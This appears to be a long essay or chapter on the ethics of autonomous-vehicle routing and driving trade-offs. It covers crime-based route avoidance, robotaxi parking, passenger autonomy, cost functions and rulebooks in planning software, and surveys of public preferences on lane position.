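Whether the "safe" routes were safer depends on what safety means. They avoided crime, but they needed slightly more turns than the fastest routes, and turns across traffic are a known predictor of collisions. A passenger who asked for a safe route might face a lower risk of robbery but a higher risk of a crash.

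Human drivers find complicated routes stressful and tend to make wrong turns on them. Google Maps and MapQuest seemed to take this into account, since their routes were simpler than the fastest ones and used highways more. An AV doesn't get lost or find turning stressful. If its developers stop penalizing complicated routes, it may take back-street shortcuts that human drivers find too much trouble. Some of those streets may be quiet partly because human drivers avoid them.

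### Avoiding a neighbourhood

Before the 2016 Olympics, Waze let users in Rio de Janeiro avoid 25 areas with above-average rates of murder, car robbery or drug trafficking. Microsoft has patented a similar idea for pedestrians. Lin asks whether routing software should avoid high-crime areas when those areas are mostly poor, and he thinks any answer will be controversial.

Software that avoids high-crime areas may discriminate, because recorded crime depends partly on where the police look for it. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 offences a year, but the police record 60 in the one they patrol heavily and 30 in the other. Software that avoids any area with more than 50 recorded offences will avoid only the first, although the two are equally dangerous. Lin connects this to the over-policing of minority communities. He adds that shops in an avoided area become less visible to potential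 customers, which could make a poor area poorer.

If the software ignores the data, the company may be negligent. If robbers attack a passenger at a junction with a long record of carjackings, the passenger could fairly ask why the car went there. Lin argues that excluding a sensitive variable such as median income for the sake of equality also creates liability if income is correlated with risk.

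The effects on poorer areas are hard to predict. Johnson and colleagues blocked the 10% of census tracts with the most crime for their size, but left highways open. Blocking every tract with above-average crime would have removed about a third of each city. For taxi trips in San Francisco, median household income was $76,660 where traffic increased and $59,279 where it decreased, so traffic moved to richer areas. In New York, it was $91,870 where traffic increased and $98,779 where it decreased, so traffic moved to somewhat poorer areas.

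Through traffic bothers residents, but some of it brings customers to shops, so whether losing it is a harm depends on the street. Leonia, New Jersey, closed many of its streets to non-residents at commuting times because of app-guided traffic, and neighbouring towns did the same. Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* (2019) reports that shops in these towns then lost customers who could no longer get through. An AV on its way to a fixed destination is less likely to stop at a shop than a human driver who notices it, so avoiding an area on through trips probably does less harm than refusing to pick people up there.

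Much of the dilemma comes from using crime in general as a measure of danger to the car. Of the three offences in the Rio feature, only car robbery plainly threatens someone driving through. A developer could use records of attacks on vehicles, by place and hour, and ignore other crimes. Those records may be biased too, but probably less so than drug arrests, which depend heavily on where police search. The developer could also check which neighbourhoods lose traffic as a result.

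Johnson and colleagues suggest avoiding high-crime areas only when traffic is light and favouring them at busy times, to limit the economic harm. They also suggest that safe routing could focus on collisions instead of crime, which seems the better default for an AV. A collision record describes a junction and its traffic more than the people who live nearby, and a city can use the same record to redesign the junction. Routing by collisions is not free of social bias, since poorer areas may have worse roads, but avoiding a dangerous left turn doesn't stigmatise a neighbourhood.

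### Where robotaxis drive and wait

A robotaxi operator also decides where its cars go when they are empty. In June 2026, residents of Westchester in Los Angeles said Waymo's cars were parking on their blocks at all hours and quiet streets had become staging areas for the fleet (ABC7 Los Angeles, *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents*, 2026).

Suppose an idle car has 30 minutes until its next passenger. Driving around at 20 km/h would add 10 km of traffic, and going to a depot 3 km away and back would add 6 km. Parking at the kerb would add none, and the next passenger would get a car sooner. But the car would take up space outside someone's home, and that resident benefits from it no more than anyone else in the city. Spreading the cars over many streets would be fairer than filling one. It would make little difference to the company, because a car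 a few hundred metres further away takes only about a minute longer to arrive.

Flocking can also involve robotaxis. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, contacted the state after the 2026 Fourth of July holiday about Waymos that had made the city's bad traffic worse. When a large event ends, each passenger has a good reason to call a car, but the operator can see all the requests at once and could send passengers to pickup points a few streets away. The operator therefore has less excuse than separate drivers, who don't know where the others are going.

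California's freeway ban also affected local streets. After Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide, its fleet went back to running mainly on local roads and minor state highways, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

A rough calculation suggests that the added danger to pedestrians is small. If a tenth of Waymo's 200 million miles a year had been on freeways and all of it moved to local streets, those streets would get 20 million extra miles a year. Waymo has had about one crash that injured a pedestrian for every 39 million miles, so this would lead to about one more every two years. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the average includes freeway miles, where there are hardly any pedestrians. Extra traffic and longer trips are probably larger drawbacks. The ban may still be right, because workers in a closed lane have a strong claim to protection, but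 part of the burden of protecting them falls on people who live on the alternative routes.

The ban also affected some passengers much more than others. A 20 km trip takes 12 minutes at a freeway speed of 100 km/h and 40 minutes at 30 km/h on local streets, while someone who travels 2 km to a restaurant loses no time. Before the ban, Waymo offered freeway rides only in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as Aguilar Prieto reported, so passengers in its other areas already had the slower service.

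The boundary of a service area raises Lin's question about avoided neighbourhoods in a stronger form, because people outside it can't use the service at all. A boundary can be justified, since it would be reckless to open everywhere at once. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) explains that Waymo expands in stages, with trials on closed courses and then on public roads. But Waymo still chooses the order in which it adds neighbourhoods. A company that starts where it expects the most revenue may leave poorer areas until last, even if it never looks at residents' income.

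A neighbourhood inside the service boundary may still have long waits if the operator keeps its idle cars elsewhere, so a map of the boundary is not enough to show whether access is equal. The idle cars that annoy people in Westchester also make it easier to get a ride there, so a city that wants equal access has to accept some in every district. To judge whether an operator treats poorer areas worse, the city would need waiting times, prices and refused requests for each neighbourhood, and would have to compare them across places with similar demand.

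### The passenger's claim to choose

The passenger might reply that it is their trip, so they should choose the route. *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy* (Fossa, 2024) examines this claim in detail. A navigation app only recommends a route, which the driver can refuse. An AV both picks the route and drives it, so it bypasses the passenger's judgment much more completely.

Fossa doesn't conclude that automated routing is bad for autonomy. The software gives people time for things that matter more to them, lets them reach unfamiliar places, and uses far more traffic information than they have. If someone only wants to arrive quickly, it carries out that intention better than they could.

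Problems arise when passengers have wishes that their destination doesn't reveal. A passenger may not want to travel along roads that collect personal data, or may object to a route that passes certain shops because the shops have paid for it. Fossa regards such advertising as manipulation if the passenger hasn't explicitly consented. Disclosure and a setting to turn it off would help, and it is hard to see what legitimate interest anyone else has in preventing that.

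However, no menu of settings will anticipate every exception to a passenger's preferences. Fossa imagines someone who prefers to avoid a neighbourhood she considers unsafe, except on an emergency trip to hospital or when she is late for an important meeting. A human driver makes such exceptions without thinking about them. An AV could partly solve this problem by showing two or three routes before each trip and letting the passenger change the route on the way.

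Fossa assumes that passengers own their AVs, and notes that shared vehicles would raise different problems. A robotaxi operator has its own interest in the route, because a car that finishes a trip sooner can take another fare. The operator can reasonably charge a passenger for a scenic detour, since it uses up the company's time, but a passenger who wants to avoid a frightening junction has a better claim to a free detour.

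Other people's claims matter more. Fossa accepts that autonomy may sometimes have to give way to collective benefits, such as less congestion and lower energy use, and that detailed control by each passenger would make those benefits harder to achieve. Central traffic management also has drawbacks, including surveillance and the risk of a cyberattack on the whole system. He does not say how to weigh these against each other.

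The two-road example helps to separate route choices that mainly affect the passenger from those that affect other people. If a passenger prefers a quiet 15 minutes by the river to a dull 12 minutes on the highway, and the river road can easily take another car, the choice affects almost nobody else. There is no reason to take that decision away from the passenger, even if neither route is better overall. But when 400 cars are already on the residential street, a passenger who insists on joining them saves 6 minutes while taking 4 minutes from the other drivers combined and 2 from the residents. Each further car does more harm than good. Although it is the passenger's trip, they have no claim to the street that the other 600 people lack.

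A toll would leave the choice to the passenger but make them take account of the harm. At the federal value of time, those 6 minutes come to $2.18. With that toll, 400 cars would use the street, because the next passenger would gain nothing by switching to it. But passengers differ in wealth, and $2.18 would deter a cleaner on the way to work more than a lawyer. The residents would also get nothing unless the city spent the money on their street.

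France has instead tried a rule, a decree of August 2022 that aims to "avoid encouraging massive use of secondary roads for through traffic", according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets*. The article questions whether apps are the main cause of congestion there and whether the decree changes their calculations. An AV operator could apply a similar rule more reliably than an app, since no driver can override it. The rule should cover only through traffic, because someone who lives on the street or is visiting a friend there has no other way to arrive by car. Ambulances and passengers on urgent trips to hospital should also be exempt, because they have a stronger claim to the 6 minutes saved than the residents have to one fewer car on their street.

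## How trade-offs are written into driving software

An exemption for ambulances on a quiet street, or a rule about how much room to leave a cyclist, has no effect on an AV until developers turn it into software. They can score each consideration and add up the scores, rank rules by priority, or train a system on examples of human driving. Many systems combine these methods. Each method puts the trade-off in a different place, which affects who can find it and who can change it.

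### Adding up penalties

Teller and Lombrozo's (2015) Google patent, *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, gives an unusually complete example of the arithmetic behind such trade-offs. In the example, an AV has stopped behind a truck that hides a traffic light, so it can't tell whether the truck is waiting at a red light or has broken down at a green one.

The software first scores the benefit of moving into the left lane. In the example, knowing the colour of the light is worth 100 points. The AV has a 60% chance of reading the light correctly from behind the truck and a 90% chance from the left lane, so moving is worth 30 points. The software then lists the bad events the move could cause and multiplies the magnitude of each by its probability.

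| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the AV | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the AV | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left lane hits the AV from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The AV hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses information it has now | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses information it has now | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
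| The move interferes with a right turn at the light | 50 | 100% if planned, otherwise 0% | 50 or 0 |

If the AV is going straight on, the penalties add up to 8 and changing lane scores 30 − 8 = 22. This is above the example's threshold of 10, so the AV changes lane. If the AV plans to turn right, the penalties add up to 58, the score is −28, and the AV stays behind the truck.

Changing one magnitude can reverse either decision. If a developer rated a collision from behind at 60,000 instead of 10,000, its penalty would rise from 3 to 18 and the score would fall from 22 to 7, so the AV would stay in its lane. If the developer cut the magnitude of the missed turn from 50 to 10, the AV would change lane even when it needed to turn right. Changing a probability can have the same effect. If the chance of hitting a pedestrian were 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the AV going straight on would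 stay in its lane. A developer would need records of a great many similar lane changes to know which figure was right.

The magnitudes also imply exchange rates. Hitting a pedestrian counts as much as missing 2,000 right turns. If a missed turn delays one passenger by two minutes, which are worth 73 cents at the federal value of time, then hitting a pedestrian costs about $1,450, a figure nobody would defend. Goodall, who reproduces the table, points out that better estimates of injury costs exist and that the magnitudes are only examples, so they are not evidence of what Google thinks a pedestrian is worth. Still, a reader could easily miss that the table undervalues hitting a pedestrian, although anyone who checks can prove it with simple arithmetic.

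Other choices are harder to spot because they concern what goes into the sum. Teller and Lombrozo say the software could count the annoyance of people in other vehicles, and could treat a crash with a police car or ambulance as worse than one with an ordinary car. Neither appears in the table, so in the example both count for nothing. They also add another 15 points to the benefit if a second process uses the colour of the light, for instance to decide when the camera can look elsewhere. That would be enough to make the AV change lane again despite the higher rating for a collision from behind.

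The developer must also choose a baseline, as with lane position. The table includes the risks of the left lane but not those of waiting behind the truck, where another vehicle could also hit the AV from behind. Teller and Lombrozo allow the software to compare the two positions instead, which would make moving look safer.

Waymo received a further patent on the method in 2022, *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2022), but this doesn't show that its cars use the method.

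### Adding fairness to the sum

The patent's sum does not reflect who bears each risk. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) tried to correct this in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* with a planner that also scores how a path distributes risk among road users.

The planner generates many possible paths and predicts where everyone nearby will go. For each path it estimates the probability p of a collision with each road user and the harm H to each person, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the crash changes a person's speed. For road user A in a crash with B, that change is

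Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between them. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian takes 95% of the combined change in speed and the car takes 5%. The planner converts Δv into harm with

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants come from American crash records and reflect how often people suffered serious injuries. Vulnerable road users have a separate set of constants. By design, the harm model leaves out age, sex and property damage. The risk R to a person is the highest value of p × H along the path.

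Next, the planner rejects any path whose risk exceeds a maximum acceptable level, unless it has no alternative. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit, for example, the AV stays behind. The guidelines of Suryana and colleagues lacked a numerical limit like this. Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a value for the limit, but say that society should agree on one.

The planner scores the remaining paths for risk, comfort and progress, and picks the lowest total. If every path exceeds the limit, it considers only risk. The risk score is

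J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The w terms are weights, and the J terms stand for four principles.

| Principle | Term, for n road users | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n | A lower average risk |
| Equal treatment | J_E = average of \|Rᵢ − Rⱼ\| over all pairs | Smaller differences in risk |
| Priority for the worst-off | J_M = (largest Hᵢ)^γ | A less severe worst case, however unlikely |
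| Responsibility | J_R = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ | Less weight on people who created the danger |

The formula can give odd results, even though each principle sounds reasonable. Suppose a path gives a cyclist a risk of 6, an oncoming driver 3 and the AV's passenger 1, in any small unit. The average risk is 3.33 and the average difference between any two people is also 3.33, so with equal weights the path scores 6.67. A second path is identical except that the passenger's risk is 3. Its average risk is 4 and its average difference is 2, so it scores 6. If the worst possible harm is the same on both paths, the planner ranks the second one higher, although it is more dangerous for the passenger and no safer for anyone else. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The planner may well have a better path than either, and a low enough weight on equality would avoid the problem.

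The exponent γ matters as much as the weights, so giving the principles equal weights does not mean they have equal influence. Suppose the worst possible harm is 0.8. J_M is then 0.107 with γ at 10 and about 0.001 with γ at 30. If the risks on a path are a few thousandths each, the worst case far outweighs everything else at γ = 10 but is a minor consideration at γ = 30.

The responsibility term is meant to discourage people from, for example, stepping out in front of an AV because they know it will stop. A person's r is higher if they break a traffic rule, drive a heavy vehicle or had more room to avoid the crash. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger. The formula should also divide the responsibility term, J_R, by the number of road users, n, as it already does with total risk. Otherwise, with ten road users, anyone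 whose r is above 0.1 counts negatively in these two terms, and the AV could improve its score by endangering them, which Geisslinger and colleagues say should never happen.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They gave its principles equal weights and compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the AV's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, because most of the others were close to zero. Both planners that considered risk were safer for everybody than the standard one. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner left the AV at similar risk and made vulnerable road users significantly safer, though they still faced more risk than anyone else.

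The risk figures come from the same model that the planner uses to minimise risk, so the simulated crashes are a more independent test. In those crashes, the ethical planner's advantage was smaller, and the harm to people outside the AV was similar to that under the selfish planner. The researchers attribute this to the small number of crashes and unavoidable errors in the risk model. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the AV, so the team left the responsibility term out of the test. The results suggest that counting other people's risk need not add much to the passenger's, but they don't show that these principles are the right ones or that equal weights are fair. In his dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Geisslinger took the weights from a survey experiment instead.

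### Risk from other people's point of view

The planner estimates everyone's risk from what the AV knows. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that other road users know different things. An AV that overtakes a car and pulls in front of it may be sure that it has enough room, while the other driver, who couldn't see it in the blind spot, is startled and may react badly. They also cite a published critique arguing that the earlier planner's principles can conflict.

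Their own planner calculates two risk costs. J_e is the AV's risk of colliding with the others, given what the AV knows about them. J_a is the others' risk of colliding with the AV, given what they probably know about it. The collective risk cost is the average:

J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2

The planner balances one of these costs against keeping to its intended path and speed. Tolksdorf and colleagues ran it in 683 scenarios: 547 T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 taken from recordings of a California freeway. Compared with a self-interested AV, which minimised only J_e, a collective AV, which minimised J_c, raised its own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered that of each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on how uncertain the others were about the AV. In one T-junction scenario, the self-interested AV turned left before another vehicle arrived, while the collective AV waited. Across all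 the T-junctions, the collective AV covered only about 1% less distance in the same time.

An AV that minimised only other road users' risk did badly, as in the lane-shift example. It put itself in much more danger than the collective AV did, without making the others consistently much safer.

The percentages have several limitations. They measure a modelled risk cost, not injuries, and the researchers set the other road users' uncertainty by hand because good models of it don't exist yet. Four-fifths of the scenarios are T-junctions, and the formula for the overall averages, as printed, counts the size of each scenario group twice, which would give T-junctions about 97% of the weight. The other vehicles also never react to the AV. A real driver would probably brake if an AV turned across their path, so the simulation may exaggerate the benefit of waiting.

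When the researchers assumed that other drivers could predict the AV well, it merged into a narrower gap. This is sensible if the assumption is true, but otherwise the AV is pushing in front of people who haven't noticed it and who share the consequences of its mistake.

### Ranking the rules

All these planners let enough of one good outweigh another. Some developers would rather say that avoiding a collision comes before a smooth ride, whatever the amounts. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain the difference with a simple cost function for steering:

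J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e is the car's distance from its intended path at each moment, and δ is the steering angle. Raising C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car stray further from the path. A developer could add collisions to the sum and weight them a million times as heavily as a jerk of the wheel, but such extreme ratios can make the calculation unstable and produce sudden, violent commands.

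Gerdes and Thornton suggest using a constraint instead of a cost, so that the software rules out every path that hits someone and then compares the rest. The software can also treat a double yellow line as a constraint. They relate costs to consequentialism, which judges an act by its results, and constraints to deontology, which judges an act by whether it follows a rule.

Constraints can conflict, however. If the AV can avoid another vehicle only by crossing the double yellow line, no path satisfies both constraints, but the software must still choose a path. The usual solution is to replace the constraints with very large penalties in such cases, with the largest penalty on the most important constraint. The hardest cases then depend on the weights that the developer hoped to avoid. A person may also be able to override a constraint. Google's cars would exceed the speed limit if the operator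 told them to, according to *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the AV company nuTonomy developed a more thorough ranking in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule in a rulebook is a formula that measures how badly a path violates it, with zero for full compliance. A speed limit rule, for example, can multiply the seconds spent above the limit by the excess speed, so an AV that has to speed does so briefly and only slightly. Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some higher-ranked rule.

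One of their examples resembles the problem of the cyclist and the double line. An obstacle blocks part of the road, and the AV has four possible paths.

| Path | Blocked | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

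Not being blocked ranks highest and a short path ranks lowest. If staying in the lane ranks above keeping clear of the obstacle, the AV takes path b and squeezes past. If the order is reversed, it takes path c and crosses the boundary. The developer can also leave these two rules unranked, and then neither b nor c is better. A cost function can't leave them unranked. But the AV still has to take one of the paths, and nuTonomy's developers added priorities until the software could rank all the paths.

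Censi and colleagues prove that a company can add priorities between unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank or add new rules at the bottom of a rulebook without reversing any preference the original rulebook settled. A country could therefore publish a short list of priorities and let companies fill in the rest. The proof doesn't cover changes to how a rule measures violations, so a company could alter the AV's behaviour a good deal without changing the ranking, for example by reducing the required clearance from 1.5 m to 1 m.

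### When a centimetre outweighs everything else

A strict ranking of rules ignores how far each rule is broken. Suppose clearance ranks above lane keeping and the AV must leave a cyclist 1.5 m. One path stays in the lane and leaves 1.49 m, while another leaves 1.50 m but takes the AV over a solid line for 60 m. The AV crosses the line, because a gain of one centimetre on the higher rule outweighs any loss on the lower one. With the opposite ranking, it would pass the cyclist at 30 cm rather than put a wheel on the line for half a second.

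Goodall describes a more dangerous case, in which an AV that must above all avoid hitting another vehicle might accelerate for a 1% chance of escaping a crash instead of braking and having a mild one. If, for example, braking leads to a certain crash at 10 km/h and accelerating to a 99% chance of one at 60 km/h, accelerating produces about 36 times as much expected crash energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. An AV programmed to minimise only the probability of a crash would still accelerate.

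Censi and colleagues avoid this error by measuring the energy that a crash would transfer to people. But if that rule has top priority and the software applies it to expected energy, any reduction in risk, however slight, outweighs any delay, and the AV will crawl past every parked van. The developer has to decide how small a risk to treat as zero, which is the same judgment call as choosing a weight.

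The order can also be hard to defend. In another of their examples, the AV must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook puts avoiding collisions that are the AV's fault above avoiding those that other people cause, so the AV hits the obstacle. That seems right here, but the same ranking would have the AV accept a serious crash caused by someone else rather than scratch a parked car through its own fault, which would put the company's liability before people's safety. Censi and colleagues say their examples are simplified and do not reproduce the company's actual rules.

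### Learning the trade-off from people

A developer can avoid writing down weights or rankings by training a neural network on recordings of human drivers. In the simplest version, the network sees a scene, predicts what the driver did, and adjusts its parameters to reduce the error:

error = Σ (what the human did − what the network predicts)²

The network outputs a path or a steering command. The formula has no terms for safety, law or courtesy, so the network learns whatever balance the drivers struck between them.

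A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of what drivers do, which can be worse than copying individual drivers. Drivers in Austrian towns left cyclists an average of 1.44 m when passing. If nothing else in the scene affected the gap, a network trained on these drivers would leave 1.44 m and break the 1.5 m rule on every pass. A network that learned the whole range of their behaviour would comply on about 40% of passes, as the drivers did, but it would also reproduce their closest passes.

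Recordings of human driving also contain implicit prices for risk. Suppose that drivers pass a parked van at 50 km/h although slowing to 30 km/h would reduce the chance of a death by 10 in a billion. They save 2.9 seconds, worth 1.8 cents, so they act as if preventing a death were worth less than $1.8 million, about an eighth of the official value of a statistical life. Most of them probably don't value a life so little. They underestimate the danger because they have passed thousands of vans without seeing anyone step out. A network trained on the recordings still learns to drive at that speed, so its driving implies the same low value, although no driver or engineer chose it.

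Developers can remove bad examples from the data, but choosing which ones to remove is itself a value judgment. If they delete every pass closer than the legal minimum of 1.5 m, they also lose most of the data on narrow streets, where leaving 1.5 m may be impossible and a good driver would wait. They could instead add a rule that blocks any pass closer than 1.5 m, but a network that has learned to leave 1.44 m would then leave exactly the legal minimum almost every time.

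Another approach is to train on preferences. People watch two short clips of driving and say which they prefer, and a model learns a score s for each clip so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The driving software then learns to get high scores. Nobody sets a weight here either, but the scores depend on who the judges are. Suppose that 75% of passengers prefer a quick, close pass to a slow, wide one, but only 10% of cyclists do. With 80 passengers and 20 cyclists as judges, 62% prefer the close pass, so it gets the higher score. With 50 of each, only 42.5% prefer it, so the wide pass scores higher. The model also counts a passenger's mild impatience and a cyclist's fear as one vote each. If nobody gets hurt in either clip, the judges can't see a risk of one in a billion, so they mostly judge comfort and how dangerous the pass looks.

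Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, combine learning with an explicit measure of harm. Their software learns by trial and error in traffic scenes from real recordings, choosing a target speed and a position on the road. It earns a reward J for driving well and incurs a cost D for the risk it creates for everyone, which combines the probability and severity of collisions. Training looks for the driving policy π that solves

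max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − λ(D(π) − η)

The designers choose η, the limit on the average risk the AV may create. Training, rather than the designers, sets λ, the weight on risk relative to progress. It raises λ when the AV's average risk exceeds the limit and lowers λ when the risk is below it.

Li and Okhrin report that their method created less risk than the methods they compared it with, while the AV still drove well. But their test made prediction easier, because the software predicted pedestrians' and cyclists' movements from their actual recorded paths, with some random error added. A real AV cannot know those paths in advance. The limit on risk also applies only to the average, and an AV that creates no risk on 99 trips and 100 units on the hundredth has the same average as one that creates one unit on every trip, although the first may have terrified somebody. During training,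 the software replays high-risk moments more often so that it learns from rare dangers, which means the developers' choice of what to replay also affects how the AV behaves.

### Who can inspect, contest and change the trade-off

| Method | Where the trade-off is | How to contest it | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Magnitudes, weights and thresholds | Show that a number implies an absurd exchange rate | Edit the number and test the effects |
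| Ranked rules | The order, and how each rule measures violations | Argue that a rule belongs higher or that a tolerance is wrong | Reorder the rules or edit the tolerance |
| Learned driving | The training data, the judges and the network's parameters | Show a pattern over many trips | Change the data or training, then test again |

Anyone with the formulas can find the flaws in the patent's magnitudes and in the responsibility term using simple arithmetic, which supports Goodall's case for explicit risk calculations. But a number on its own means little to most people. A cyclist who learns that her safety has a weight of 0.3 still doesn't know how much room the AV will leave her.

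A ranking is easier to discuss in public, because people can understand "clearance before lane keeping" without mathematics. In *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) grant that rules are easy to explain, but object that developers would need a rule for every unusual case in advance and that the rules would conflict in countless ways. A weighted sum gives an answer even in cases nobody foresaw, although the answer may be bad.

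Learned driving is the hardest to inspect, even for the company that makes it. No single parameter sets how much room the AV gives cyclists, and more training to widen the gap may also change how it merges or brakes. Written reasons like those in *DriveFoundry* help only partly, because the AV may have moved over for a reason other than the one given. Li and Okhrin's method is easier to question because they specify the measure of harm and the limit, even though the driving policy is still a neural network.

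In practice, the public's ability to examine these trade-offs depends more on access to the software than on how it encodes them. Geisslinger and colleagues published their planner's code, so a critic can run it with different weights. If an operator keeps its weights secret, the public learns no more about the trade-offs than it would if the operator used a network with no explicit weights.

People outside the company can still measure what the AVs do. Cyclists in a robotaxi's service area could use the same kind of sensors as the Austrian volunteers. If passing distances varied by about 40 cm, 400 passes would give the fleet's average to within about 4 cm, enough to tell a fleet that leaves 1.4 m from one that leaves 1.5 m, whichever method the software uses to set the distance.

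## What people say when asked how the car should drive

Cyclists can measure how much room a fleet leaves them, but they need a standard to judge whether it is enough. A developer or regulator could look for one by asking the public. Most surveys on AV ethics have asked whom a car should hit in an unavoidable crash, but a few recent ones ask about ordinary driving.

### A slider between two vehicles

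In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked 1,807 people in Germany a version of Lin's question about lane position. Each person saw one picture of a yellow AV between two other road users and moved it left or right with a 99-step slider. The researchers explained that a crash was very unlikely, that moving closer to a vehicle made hitting it more likely, and that the AV could not hit both. Red bars under the two vehicles showed the probabilities. The total chance of a crash was lowest in the middle and grew exponentially on either side, much as in the worked example of a truck and a small car.

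Respondents also had to assume that a crash would kill everyone involved, so its severity depended only on how many people were in the vehicles. The picture had 29 versions. The cars on either side held one to five people, a cyclist sometimes replaced the car on the right, and some respondents had to imagine riding in the AV.

On average, people moved the AV towards the vehicle with fewer people. When the AV was empty and one neighbouring car held a single person, respondents moved the AV about 2.2 steps further from the other car for each extra passenger in that car. They therefore moved it about 9 of the 99 steps when the other car held five passengers instead of one. Respondents who imagined riding in the AV moved it 1.6 steps per extra passenger, or about 6.5 steps in all, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

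A rider who cared only about their own safety would have stayed in the middle. Krügel and Uhl invited some people back to check that they understood this, and 99 of 108 correctly said that the AV was least likely to crash in the middle. The riders seem to have knowingly accepted a little more risk to protect a larger group.

This differs from what Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found in 2016, when they asked about unavoidable crashes. People approved of AVs that would sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians, but preferred to ride in ones that protected passengers no matter what. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more altruistic when they would be risking death rather than facing certain death, just as someone may be more willing to enter a burning building to save a child if they have a chance of surviving.

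However, the riders risked nothing by being generous, because the danger was imaginary. Krügel and Uhl propose a stricter test in which respondents lose money whenever "their" car crashes. The survey was also too small to show that riders and observers want the same thing. Allowing for chance, riders might shift the AV anywhere from half as far as observers do to somewhat further than they do.

Riders who chose a smaller shift than observers would not necessarily be selfish. If an empty AV drives between a car with five people and a car with one, a crash kills five or one. With a rider in the AV, it kills six or two, so the ratio falls from 5 to 3. In the formula for lane position, if the chance of a crash halves every 14 cm, the shift that minimises expected deaths falls from 16 cm to 11 cm. Krügel and Uhl allowed for this by comparing pictures with equal numbers of potential deaths, and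 again found no significant difference between riders and observers.

Cyclists had only a small effect on the answers. With one person on each side, respondents left the cyclist slightly more room than the car driver, but the difference could easily be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper, Krügel and Uhl's *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2022), also reports that when the car on the left held four or five people, respondents left a cyclist on the right significantly more room than a lone driver in the same place. Krügel and Uhl suggest that cyclists might deserve a bonus because they endanger other people less. Vulnerability can't explain the result, because every crash in the survey was fatal to everyone involved. For the same reason, the survey can't show how much extra room people think a cyclist's vulnerability deserves, which is what a developer most needs to know.

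### How much people agree

Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, compared almost 11,000 people in eight countries with different cultures. In every country, the vast majority weighed the chance of a crash against its severity rather than simply minimising the chance. Results hardly differed between countries, and the conflict between what people approve of and what they want to ride in disappeared in all of them. Cyclists did not get a bonus beyond what their vulnerability justified in any country, so the small German bonus may have been a fluke. Krügel and Uhl conclude that a global consensus is easier to reach on everyday risk than on crashes.

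This is good evidence against programming an AV only to minimize the number of crashes, but it doesn't show how far the AV should move. A developer can't satisfy both someone who would shift it by 2 cm and someone who would shift it by 20 cm, even though both take severity into account.

Research on crash dilemmas has the same problem. Krügel (2024), in a dissertation also titled *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, describes the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected almost 40 million answers from 233 countries and territories. It found three clusters of countries, which differed mainly in how strong some preferences were, and software has to represent that strength as a number. For example, the preference for sparing younger people was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one.

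Similar national averages also don't show that people within each country agree. The 2024 article on the German survey reports averages and standard errors, not the distribution of individual answers, but its regression results reveal how widely the answers varied. If L is the log-likelihood of a regression with normally distributed errors and n is the number of answers, the standard deviation around the trend is

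σ = √(exp(−2L/n − 1) / 2π)

For the empty AV, L is −2,139.88 and n is 492, which gives a shift of about 19 steps, about twice the 9-step shift that four extra passengers produced. Across versions of the task, the number of passengers explains only about 1.5% to 6% of the variation in answers. If the answers followed a bell curve, roughly three people in ten would have put the AV closer to the car with five people than to the car with one.

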